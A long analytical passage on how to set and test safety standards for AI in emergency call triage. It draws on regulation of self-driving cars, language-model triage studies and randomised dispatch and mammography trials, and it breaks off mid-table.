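Rail engineers use two principles that don't set a numerical target. The French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, so one hazard may grow if others shrink enough. The British principle requires an operator to make risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. This duty continues even after a system meets a benchmark. If a cheap rule for transferring certain callers to a person would halve the improved version's misses, the county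 would have to add it, even though the software already outperforms its staff.

For self-driving cars, the main question has been which human drivers to compare them with. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, held that licensing them is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". If they do, it held, unavoidable residual risk is no reason to refuse a licence. It even thought that introducing such systems might be ethically required where they could prevent harm. But it did not say which drivers to use for the comparison or how large the improvement must be.

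Another of the commission's rules forbids offsetting victims against one another when an accident is unavoidable. The commission held that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but that choosing victims by features such as age or gender is not. The rule can therefore be consistent with a balance of risks, which adds up harms to different people.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines two standards. The government must write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making the roads safer than they would otherwise be. A car could meet the first standard and fail the second, for example if it drove as safely as a careful person but was so convenient that people took it instead of the train. The section containing these standards is not yet in force.

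The government published its draft principles for consultation in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). It describes three standards that the Law Commissions had considered:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through his or her own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

The department chose the first, which it regards as stricter than the third because average drivers include people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a stricter standard. The department decided against a stricter one, partly because nobody had defined it and partly because it expected that doing so would delay the safety benefits.

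It also decided against a numerical target. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Collision rates vary by type of road, police data are unreliable in some regions, and collision figures would be available only after the authorisation decision. The draft instead lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, which officials can test much as a driving examiner would.

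This is a sensible response to the difficulty of measuring rare failures, but the department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. A driving test works for people because someone who can handle a roundabout and a wet road can usually handle a fallen tree. It is less clear that software generalises in the same way. The annual monitoring that the law requires after authorisation is the real check on this assumption.

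The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires them to be free of unreasonable safety risks compared with similar transport services. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the technology. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion, but allows manufacturers to use other measures if they can justify them.

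A standard of one death per 10 million hours is stricter than the American traffic death rate of 2013, which was about 2.7 per 10 million hours at 25 miles per hour, the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed for their test fleet. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to support a claim of meeting the standard, which would take 100 vehicles running day and night about 34 years. The standard can guide a design, but no manufacturer could confirm by test driving before release that a system meets it.

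### The rules for emergency calls

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, fire or medical services or sets their priority, or triages emergency patients. A supplier must design a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and must state that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

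The Act sets no maximum miss rate and names no benchmark, so "appropriate" could mean any of the five standards in the table. Its requirement that metrics be relevant should at least rule out reporting only overall accuracy. An amending law gave suppliers more time by postponing the duties for uses on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

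American 911 call centres have a numerical standard for how quickly they answer calls. In Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls*, Tony Bueno, the director of the city's centre, says it had met the 15-second and 20-second answering targets every month for 18 months. The article gives no figure for how often operators recognised an emergency or chose the right priority.

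Milwaukee has started using software to analyse recordings of every call and check whether operators followed their training, for instance by asking questions in the proper order. That comes closer to measuring correctness, but an operator can ask every question in order and still misjudge the answers. (The city does not use this software during live calls.)

A target based only on answering speed favours automation, because software that answers instantly scores 100% however badly it handles the call. Both versions of the software in the invented centre would meet Milwaukee's target, including the one that misses more emergencies than the staff do. A centre that has never measured its own miss rate can't apply the standards based on its average call-taker, its careful call-takers or the service it would provide without the software.

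### The argument for deploying early

A strict standard also delays good systems, and the delay can cost lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many for self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their scenarios:

| | Release when slightly safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
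| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until the cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers adopt the nearly perfect cars faster. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about adoption, improvement and the safety of ordinary cars. In most of these, early release saved more lives in the short term. Over the long term, according to the abstract of their report, waiting never led to fewer deaths than early release, and at best led to about as many.

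Self-driving cars improve by driving. A large fleet meets unusual situations faster than a small test fleet, so releasing the cars earlier puts more of them on the road and also makes them safer sooner.

Most of the benefit therefore depends on how widely the cars are used and how much they improve after release. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars that were 10% safer and covered 5% of the miles would have saved about 185 of them. At 80% of the miles, the same cars would have saved about 3,000, and cars that were 90% safer would have saved about 27,000. If the cars never improved beyond 10% safer, nearly nine tenths of those 27,000 lives would not be saved.

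Systems may improve less after deployment than hoped. Progress tends to slow down, as Littlewood and Strigini found with conventional software, and it requires someone to find out about the failures. A car company usually learns of a serious crash the same day, but a call centre may not learn of a missed emergency unless it can link calls to hospital or death records. Without that link, the argument for early deployment is much weaker.

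Another objection is that the software may harm different people from those it helps. Suppose the improved version in the invented centre reduces misses from 100 to 80 among the 1,000 callers, 100 of whom speak English as a second language. In that group, misses rise from 15 with the staff to 30 with the software, while among the other 900 callers they fall from 85 to 50. The second-language speakers now face twice the risk they did before, and none of them agreed to the exchange. The Department for Transport's draft addresses the equivalent problem on the roads by requiring that vehicles not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. A defender of early deployment could accept such a condition and keep the main argument, but checking it requires a separate failure rate for each group and therefore many more cases.

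An average error rate can hide changes in how a service fails, as well as changes in whom it harms. When human staff miss calls, the misses are spread over many people and shifts. A faulty update can make software miss every caller who uses a certain phrase, starting on the same night everywhere. If engineers fix the fault by morning, the annual rate may barely change, but the harm would have been far greater if nobody had noticed for a month. Comparing averages doesn't account for the advantage of a service that can't fail in this way.

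Knowing when a system has reached the threshold is also difficult. Under Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that a fleet causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who adopted the "10% safer" rule would therefore have to rely on injuries, crashes or simulations, and might approve a car that was actually 10% more dangerous. RAND's article acknowledges that no accepted method exists for telling whether a car has reached a given level of safety.

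Kalra herself did not conclude that cars should go on sale as soon as they beat the average driver. She thought the right answer was probably somewhere between that point and near perfection, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than waiting. (Her husband had co-founded Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.)

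I think early use of AI in call centres is easiest to defend when it serves callers who would otherwise get no answer and the centre records what happens to them.

### Comparison where nobody knows the right answer

All of these standards require someone to tell a failure from a success, but for some decisions nobody can, even afterwards. If a call-taker sends an ambulance to an elderly man who has fallen, and he recovers, it may never be clear whether he needed it within eight minutes or could have waited forty.

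Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a way to argue for deployment in such conditions. A *safety case* is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In their pattern, the developer claims only that the AI system is at least as safe as an accepted comparator, usually the existing human process. The developer first justifies the choice of comparator and checks that it and the AI system do the same task under the same conditions. The developer then takes measurements that don't require a correct answer, such as how consistent the decisions are, how well the system handles controlled tasks and how it performs when people try to make it fail. Finally, the developer must show, with stated confidence, that any shortfall against the comparator is smaller than a *non-inferiority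 margin*, the largest shortfall the parties agreed in advance to tolerate.

Their worked example concerns government tenders. Two people normally score each bid independently, and a pilot system replaced one of them with a language model, GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring criteria but no past decisions. On 200 synthetic tenders, the two human reviewers were inconsistent with each other 3.0% of the time, and the AI and human reviewers 2.8% of the time. The marginal risk is the difference:

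MR = R(AI + human) − R(human + human) = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues conclude that agencies can safely adopt the AI reviewer alongside human reviewers or as a partial replacement for them.

The evidence is thinner than that conclusion suggests. On 200 tenders, 0.2 points is less than half a tender. The margin was 5%, but the comparison with it uses the AI–human rate of 2.8% instead of the difference between the two rates, so it tests whether inconsistency is low and not whether it has grown. Even that is doubtful if each tender counts as one agreement or disagreement, because five disagreements in 200 would give a 95% upper bound of about 5.3%. (A finer measure, with several scores per tender, might do better.)

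A larger trial would not solve the more fundamental problem that the "no more inconsistent than two people" test measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose two dispatchers each miss 10 of the same 100 emergencies. They both miss seven of the same calls, and each misses three that the other catches, so they disagree about six. A model that misses exactly the same 10 calls as the first dispatcher never disagrees with her, so it passes. A model that misses only one call, which she also misses, disagrees with her about nine, so it fails even though it misses a tenth as many emergencies as the first model.

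Shared errors are a greater problem when a model replaces one of two reviewers, because the second reviewer is there to catch the first one's mistakes. A model that has learned to judge as people do may agree with the human reviewer most reliably on the cases that both get wrong. Disagreements are more informative if a panel of experts investigates them, but the panel also needs a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed, because it can't find shared errors by reviewing only disputes.

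Emergency services are better placed than tender offices to find out whether a decision was right. Where hospital records or a register like Denmark's can supply the right answer, a centre has no good reason to measure only agreement. It can keep the comparative pattern for calls whose right priority is still disputed after the outcome is known, like that of the man who fell.

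## Tests on recorded cases, written scenarios and simulations

A centre that has chosen a standard needs evidence about the software before any caller depends on it. The easiest evidence to get comes from records of past patients, scenarios written by clinicians and conversations with simulated callers, where people already know the right answers, or think they do.

Testers usually make emergencies far more common in these cases than in real life. In Copenhagen about 0.66% of calls were cardiac arrests, so a random sample would need about 61,000 calls to include 400 arrests. An *enriched set* could include the same number in only 800 calls, by combining 400 arrests with 400 other calls. If the software recognises 380 of the 400 arrests, its sensitivity is 95% (95% confidence interval roughly 92% to 97%). Testers can therefore get a usefully precise estimate without waiting years for enough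 emergencies to happen.

### Correcting for how rare emergencies are

A test set enriched with emergencies overstates the share of alarms that are correct. The table compares results for software with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity when half the calls are emergencies and when 0.66% are.

| Per 100,000 calls | Half are emergencies | 0.66% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 50,000 | 660 |
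| True alarms | 47,500 | 627 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,934 |
| Positive predictive value | 90.5% | 5.9% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of an emergency by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. In the enriched set, the odds are even before an alarm and 9.5 to 1 after it. On the real line, they rise from about 1 to 151 to only about 1 to 16, so dispatchers would face about 16 false alarms for each true one.

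Specificity would have to be about 99.4% for half the alarms on the real line to be true. An enriched set with 400 ordinary calls can't show that. Even if the software raised no false alarms in the test, by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.75%, and at that rate more than half the alarms would be false. The test therefore needs thousands of ordinary calls as well as hundreds of emergencies. Ordinary calls are easy to find, but someone has to confirm that they were ordinary.

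The correction also fails if the testers choose textbook emergencies or leave out calls that are hard to classify as an emergency or a nuisance, because sensitivity and specificity will then be lower on live calls than in the test.

### Real patients, judged against their physicians

A test can keep the real frequencies by including every patient. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of seven language models on the records of 39,375 people who came to a university hospital's emergency department in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Each record gave the patient's age and symptoms, and vital signs if the physician had noted them. Each model had to assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale of urgency, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient would be admitted.

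The best model, DeepSeek, chose the same urgency level as the physician for 59.4% of patients, according to the results table (the abstract gives 61.7%). Grok scored lowest, at 34.2%. These percentages leave out unusable answers, such as the name of a clinic that doesn't exist. Nearly one in ten of DeepSeek's answers (3,794) were unusable. Counting them as failures, which they would be in a working department, lowers its score to about 54%.

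The study does not report how many of the most urgent patients each model ranked too low. All seven models tended to over-triage on average, but they could still have missed many emergencies. GPT-5 in its Instant mode also tended to over-triage, yet it predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at this task, predicted admission for about three quarters of them.

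The choice of the shock room is the closest thing to a test of whether a model recognises the sickest patients. Claude Sonnet 4's *F1 score* for the shock room was 0.185. This score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so if the two were equal, the model would have identified fewer than one in five of the shock-room patients. Nedos and colleagues found that it assigned many of them to internal medicine instead.

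The researchers counted the physicians' decisions as correct and did not follow up with the patients, so a model that spotted an emergency the physician had missed would be marked wrong. The records also contain the details a physician thought worth writing down, which helps a model much more than an unsorted account from a telephone caller would.

### Accuracy and missed emergencies in written scenarios

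Written scenarios don't reflect how often emergencies occur in practice, but they make it easy to count missed emergencies separately. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in Chinese, 25 of which needed immediate emergency care. They gave each scenario to six models three times, and two urologists classified the 900 answers as sending the patient to the emergency department, to a routine appointment or home. Overall accuracy was 89.1%. They point out that always recommending the emergency department would score 50% and miss no emergencies.

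The models gave 44 answers that were not urgent enough, but only six involved an emergency. Five of those came from Claude Opus 4.8 and one from Kimi 3.0, while the other four models missed no emergencies. The remaining 38 answers recommended staying home when the patient needed a routine appointment. In one emergency scenario, a diabetic patient had numbness and swelling near the genitals and a low fever, signs of a possible fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue. Claude partly attributed the numbness to diabetes and suggested an ordinary appointment "today or tomorrow".

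Each model's 75 answers about emergencies covered only 25 different emergencies, so even with a perfect score, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 11%. An answer can also give the correct triage level but include unsafe advice. Kimi and DeepSeek correctly sent a patient with a trapped, swollen foreskin to the emergency department, but also explained how to force it back by hand, which both urologists judged unsafe.

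In Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, a quarter of the 112 scenarios were emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. The confidence interval, which allowed for repeated use of related scenarios, was 1.8% to 15.9%. Treating all 415 trials as independent would have given about 4% to 8%. Of all the wrong answers, 97.1% were too urgent. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of them.

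The most widely discussed result concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 scenarios, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care and whether the patient reported a friend's opinion, usually that the problem wasn't serious. Half the scenarios had only one correct level of urgency. For the emergencies among these, the system under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

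| Test | Emergencies as a share of cases | Overall accuracy | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, six models | 50% | 80.7–94.0% | 1.3% (6 of 450) |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots | 25% | 42.0–71.8% | 5.5% (23 of 415) |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health | 13% | 66% | 51.6% (33 of 64) |

ChatGPT Health was more accurate than many of the psychiatric chatbots, but it under-triaged emergencies about nine times as often. Adding laboratory results and vital signs raised its overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, yet the number of under-triaged emergencies went from 15 of 32 to 18 of 32, an increase small enough to be chance. In a test on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, the more accurate models also under-triaged less often. The three models' exact accuracy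 was 77.3%, 70.7% and 63.3%, and they under-triaged 4, 8 and 11 of 50 high-risk cases, respectively.

The 51.6% miss rate also comes from 64 responses about only two medical situations, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The system identified that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, but treated it as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Pooling all six conditions would give a miss rate of 17%. Neither rate estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use, because the researchers chose how many cases of each condition to include.

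### How the answer format changes the result

The prompt in that test required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters and not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the same four emergency scenarios (the two conditions, each with and without test results). The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% when they received a message in a patient's style and could answer freely, and 21% when they received the same message but had to answer with one of the four letters.

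All the free-text failures were recommendations to see someone the same day. The scale had no level for that, so the language models judging the answers scored it as "within 24–48 hours". Whether it should count as a missed emergency depends on how fast the patient was getting worse. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report, but the test ended before any patient could reply.

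The effect doesn't always go in that direction. In an earlier experiment by the same group, using its own asthma scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not retest ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown that its 33 misses were an artefact of the test. But a rate that can triple with the answer format is hard to compare with any fixed standard. A call centre should test software in the same format it will use in practice. Requiring the software to answer with a code is realistic if it assigns ambulance priorities, but not if it talks to callers.

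### Simulated callers

Recorded calls are especially limited for testing software that asks questions, because the caller on the recording answers only what the original dispatcher asked. If the dispatcher never asked about breathing, the software can't ask either, and its best question may go untested.

A simulated caller can answer new questions. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used one language model as the caller and another as the dispatcher. It paired each of 50 patients from hospital records with two kinds of caller, such as a relative, a bystander or someone who speaks limited English, to produce 100 calls. The dispatcher model had to work through the phases of a standard call, from finding the location to giving advice until help arrived. Four physicians reviewed the results and found that the dispatcher contacted the right services in 94% of calls and gave advice in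 91%.

These figures measure whether the dispatcher model followed the procedure, not how often it under-triaged. Only eight of the 50 patients had a life-critical emergency, so even if the model had caught all eight, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 31%. Li and colleagues present the system as a way to try out call-handling rules, not as a replacement for dispatchers.

A simulated caller also starts from a written list of facts. A real caller may misunderstand what is happening, or may describe a dying man's gasps as snoring. A language model can imitate such mistakes, but only those its designers think of. Automated scoring rated the emotion in the generated dialogue as 90.4% neutral, which is realistic for a dispatcher but too calm for a caller whose father has just collapsed.

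A simulation can also reveal the correct answer to the model being tested. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) chose 200 hospital cases from each of five urgency levels and had GPT-4.1 write a conversation between nurse and patient for each case. GPT-5.2 then read the conversation along with the patient's measurements and recognised 94.5% of the high-urgency cases. But the researchers had given GPT-4.1 the correct level and a description of how patients at each level behave, for example that the most urgent might barely respond and the least urgent mainly wanted reassurance. GPT-5.2 may therefore have recognised some of the high-urgency cases from cues that GPT-4.1 wrote into the dialogue to match the label.

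### Putting real frequencies back

Testers can partly repair an artificial mix of cases by weighting the results. In January 2026, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), proposed this for tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in use.

Their example combines the refusal rates of the model Claude 3 Haiku in one benchmark with the frequency of each kind of request in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula. (For violence and sexual content, the values they print don't follow from it.)

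| Kind of request | Test prompts not refused | Requests per million in use | Expected failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

The model has its highest failure rate on prompts about violence, but sexual content produces about six times as many expected failures as violence because people ask for it much more often. A single failure on self-harm may be worse than many failures on other topics, and Yu and colleagues recommend accounting for severity as well as frequency.

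The same weighting would make the ChatGPT Health results easier to interpret. It missed 87.5% of the asthma responses, 15.6% of the diabetic ones and none of the textbook emergencies. If those made up 10%, 5% and 85% of the emergencies that users bring (invented shares), the expected miss rate would be

0.10 × 87.5% + 0.05 × 15.6% + 0.85 × 0% = 9.5%.

If 2% of cases were asthma and 1% were diabetic, it would be about 1.9%. That figure depends heavily on these shares, which the test can't measure. It also depends on whether one asthma scenario can represent all asthma attacks, which is doubtful.

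Driving simulators can apply the weighting case by case, with a method called *importance sampling*. The simulator generates dangerous situations more often than they occur, then gives each result a weight to compensate:

weight = probability of the situation on the road / probability in the simulator.

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all the crashes, divided by the number of simulated trips.

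Say a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on one trip in 10,000, and the simulator makes this happen on half of its trips. In 10,000 simulated trips, a pedestrian steps out on 5,000, and the car crashes on 100 of those. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or two crashes per million trips. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million trips to produce 100 such crashes.

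The estimate is only as accurate as the model of the world that supplies its probabilities. If the simulator assumes that pedestrians step out on one trip in 10,000 and they actually do so on one in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate will also be too low if simulated pedestrians jump back more readily than real ones do, and it will leave out any risk from situations the designers didn't include. Running the simulator for longer makes the estimate more precise but corrects none of these errors.

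Concentrating on the expected danger can also make the estimate unstable. Trips without a pedestrian have a weight of about 2, because the simulator generates them half as often as they occur. One crash on such a trip would raise the estimate from 2 to about 202 per million trips.

A call centre could use the same idea on its archive, where the frequencies are real. It might review every call that dispatchers marked urgent and a random one in 100 of the rest, counting each call in that sample as 100. The estimate would be noisy, because a single emergency found in the sample would count as 100 emergencies, but leaving those calls out would hide the emergencies that dispatchers had missed.

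### What tests can rule out before live use

These tests give stronger grounds for rejecting software than for approving it. If a centre allows at most 5% of emergencies to be missed, and the software misses 20 of 200 in a fair test, even the lower 95% bound on its miss rate is about 6.7%. Once the centre has checked that the answer format didn't cause the failures, it can reject the software without having put any caller at risk. If the software misses none of the 200, the upper 95% bound is 1.5%, but this applies only to emergencies like those in the test.

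The centre can also reject software for its false alarms without a live trial, because nearly 10,000 of them per 100,000 calls would clearly overwhelm the dispatchers. Inconsistency is also easy to check. When Cai and colleagues repeated each scenario three times, the least consistent model gave the same triage level every time for only 78% of the scenarios, and the most consistent for 96%.

Replaying old cases is especially useful after an update. Two versions may each miss 50 of the same 500 emergencies, but if the new one misses 20 that the old one caught, engineers can examine those 20 before releasing it. Some of the cases should stay private, because a model may have been trained on published ones.

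No replay or written scenario includes a dispatcher deciding whether to believe the alert. Running the software silently on live calls would add real callers and bad telephone lines, but it still wouldn't test that decision, because the dispatcher wouldn't see the alerts.

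## Randomised trials

To find out how an alert affects a dispatcher's decisions, a centre has to show it on randomly chosen calls and withhold it on the rest. In such a randomised trial, the two groups should be alike apart from the alert, so any difference in outcome too large to be due to chance must come from the alert.

Randomised trials of medical AI tools were still rare when Copenhagen ran one. Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, looked for every such trial published up to July 2021 and found 39. The AI tool did better than usual care in 30 of them, but 35 had fewer than 1,000 participants. A trial of that size can show that a tool helps doctors find more polyps, but it is far too small to rule out that the tool occasionally leads to a death.

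### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues ran their trial on calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a call as a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and the dispatcher could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. In the other group, the computer logged the time of the alert but did not display the alert.

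| Stage | Calls |
|---|---|
| The centre received | 226,130 |
| The model processed | 169,049 |
| The model suspected an arrest in | 5,847 |
| The computer randomised | 5,242 |
| The researchers analysed (confirmed arrests) | 654 |

Most of the 4,588 calls excluded after randomisation were false alerts. The others included repeat calls about the same patient and calls in which someone had already started CPR. Excluding cases after randomisation can bias a trial if the reason for exclusion depends on the group. Here it could hardly have depended on the group, because the Danish register lists an arrest whether or not the dispatcher saw an alert.

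Over all the calls it processed, the model recognised a larger share of arrests than the dispatchers did (85.0% against 77.5%) but raised far more false alarms. That compares the model with people. The randomised result compares people who saw the alert with people who didn't:

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
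| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

The difference in recognition is 2.6 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.931 × 0.069 / 318 + 0.905 × 0.095 / 336) = 2.14 points,

so the 95% confidence interval is 2.6 ± 1.96 × 2.14, or roughly −1.6 to +6.8 points. At the bottom of that range, the alert makes dispatchers miss 1.6 more arrests in every 100. At the top, it prevents more than two thirds of the 9.5 they would otherwise miss. A centre would switch off a tool with the first effect and gladly pay for one with the second, and the trial can't tell them apart. It therefore shows neither that the alert helps nor that it makes no difference. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.15, although these counts give about 0.23. Neither is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.)

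The trial was too small partly because Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a 10-point improvement, which required 356 arrests in each group. They chose 10 points because the model had outperformed dispatchers by about that much in an earlier study. But that study compared them on all arrests, while the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. Even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, the improvement would have been 9.5 points, so a 10-point improvement was impossible. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2.6 points would need about 1,750 arrests in each group, which would take about seven years at Copenhagen's pace.

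Restricting the comparison to flagged arrests also hides one possible harm from the model. It misses about 15% of arrests, and a dispatcher who expects an alert may be reassured when none comes. Dispatchers had less reason to be reassured by a missing alert during the trial than they would in ordinary use, because the computer suppressed half of the alerts and the model was down for about a quarter of calls. The downtime probably didn't bias the comparison, because according to Blomberg and colleagues it fell evenly across dispatchers and times of day, but it would have reduced any benefit to the city by about a quarter.

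The same dispatchers also took calls in both groups. If they learned from the alerts to recognise arrests sooner, they would also have done better on calls without alerts, making the difference between the groups look smaller. The main analysis left out false alerts, so it measured whether alerts helped dispatchers recognise arrests but not the burden of false alerts. Dispatchers in the alert group received 2,122 false alerts, nearly seven for every arrest in the analysis.

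### Which patient gets the ambulance

A September 2026 review by Lee and colleagues found only one other randomised trial of AI in dispatch. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in two Swedish regions where several low-priority patients were waiting when one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button. For a random half of these decisions, the software then marked the patient it rated most at risk. The dispatcher still made the choice and consulted the nurses who had taken the calls.

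The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to be sickest on a standard score based on vital signs. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 decisions with the software and 62.5% of 585 without it. A random choice would have been correct 55.7% of the time, partly because ties counted as correct. The software therefore raised the dispatchers' advantage over chance from about 7 percentage points to nearly 13.

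This result is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.63, and a ratio of 1 means no effect. The researchers filled in missing vital signs using a method that relies on random numbers, and they acknowledge that changing the random seed can change whether the result is significant. They had planned for 1,500 decisions but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis.

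Some dispatchers may also have bypassed the randomisation. The researchers excluded 350 attempts in which the dispatcher ran a new comparison of the same patients before sending an ambulance. Of these, 200 were first assigned to the group without advice, which suggests that some dispatchers ran the comparison again in the hope of getting advice. Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high and had "some concerns" about bias in the Copenhagen trial.

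Still, the software clearly influenced the dispatchers. They chose the patient it ranked highest 80.9% of the time when they could see the ranking and 54.0% of the time when they could not. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice and had time to consider it, while in Copenhagen the advice interrupted emergency calls and was usually wrong. That may explain part of the difference, though the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

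The other dispatch studies in the review were not randomised. Lee and colleagues describe an evaluation by Byrsell and co-workers in which software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, against 94 for dispatchers. The Copenhagen model had about the same lead, but it did not make dispatchers any faster. Research on strokes is at an earlier stage. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) is an exploratory evaluation, using past calls, of a model that supports dispatchers.

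### Showing that a system is not much worse

The Copenhagen trial tested for an improvement. But a centre may want software for another reason, such as freeing staff, and need to know only that it doesn't make care noticeably worse. A non-significant result in an ordinary trial doesn't show this, because a small enough trial will miss almost any difference. A *non-inferiority trial* starts from the assumption that the new system is unacceptably worse. The system passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the non-inferiority margin.

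The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used this design to study a rare and serious failure. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast-cancer screening. In the AI group, software assigned each examination to one reader or two and helped the readers look for cancers. This reduced the reading work by 44%, but a second reader might have caught cancers that a single reader missed.

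The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Researchers use them as a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to assess, trial leader Kristina Lång told Bloomberg (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, The Straits Times). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts below are from NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*.

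| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

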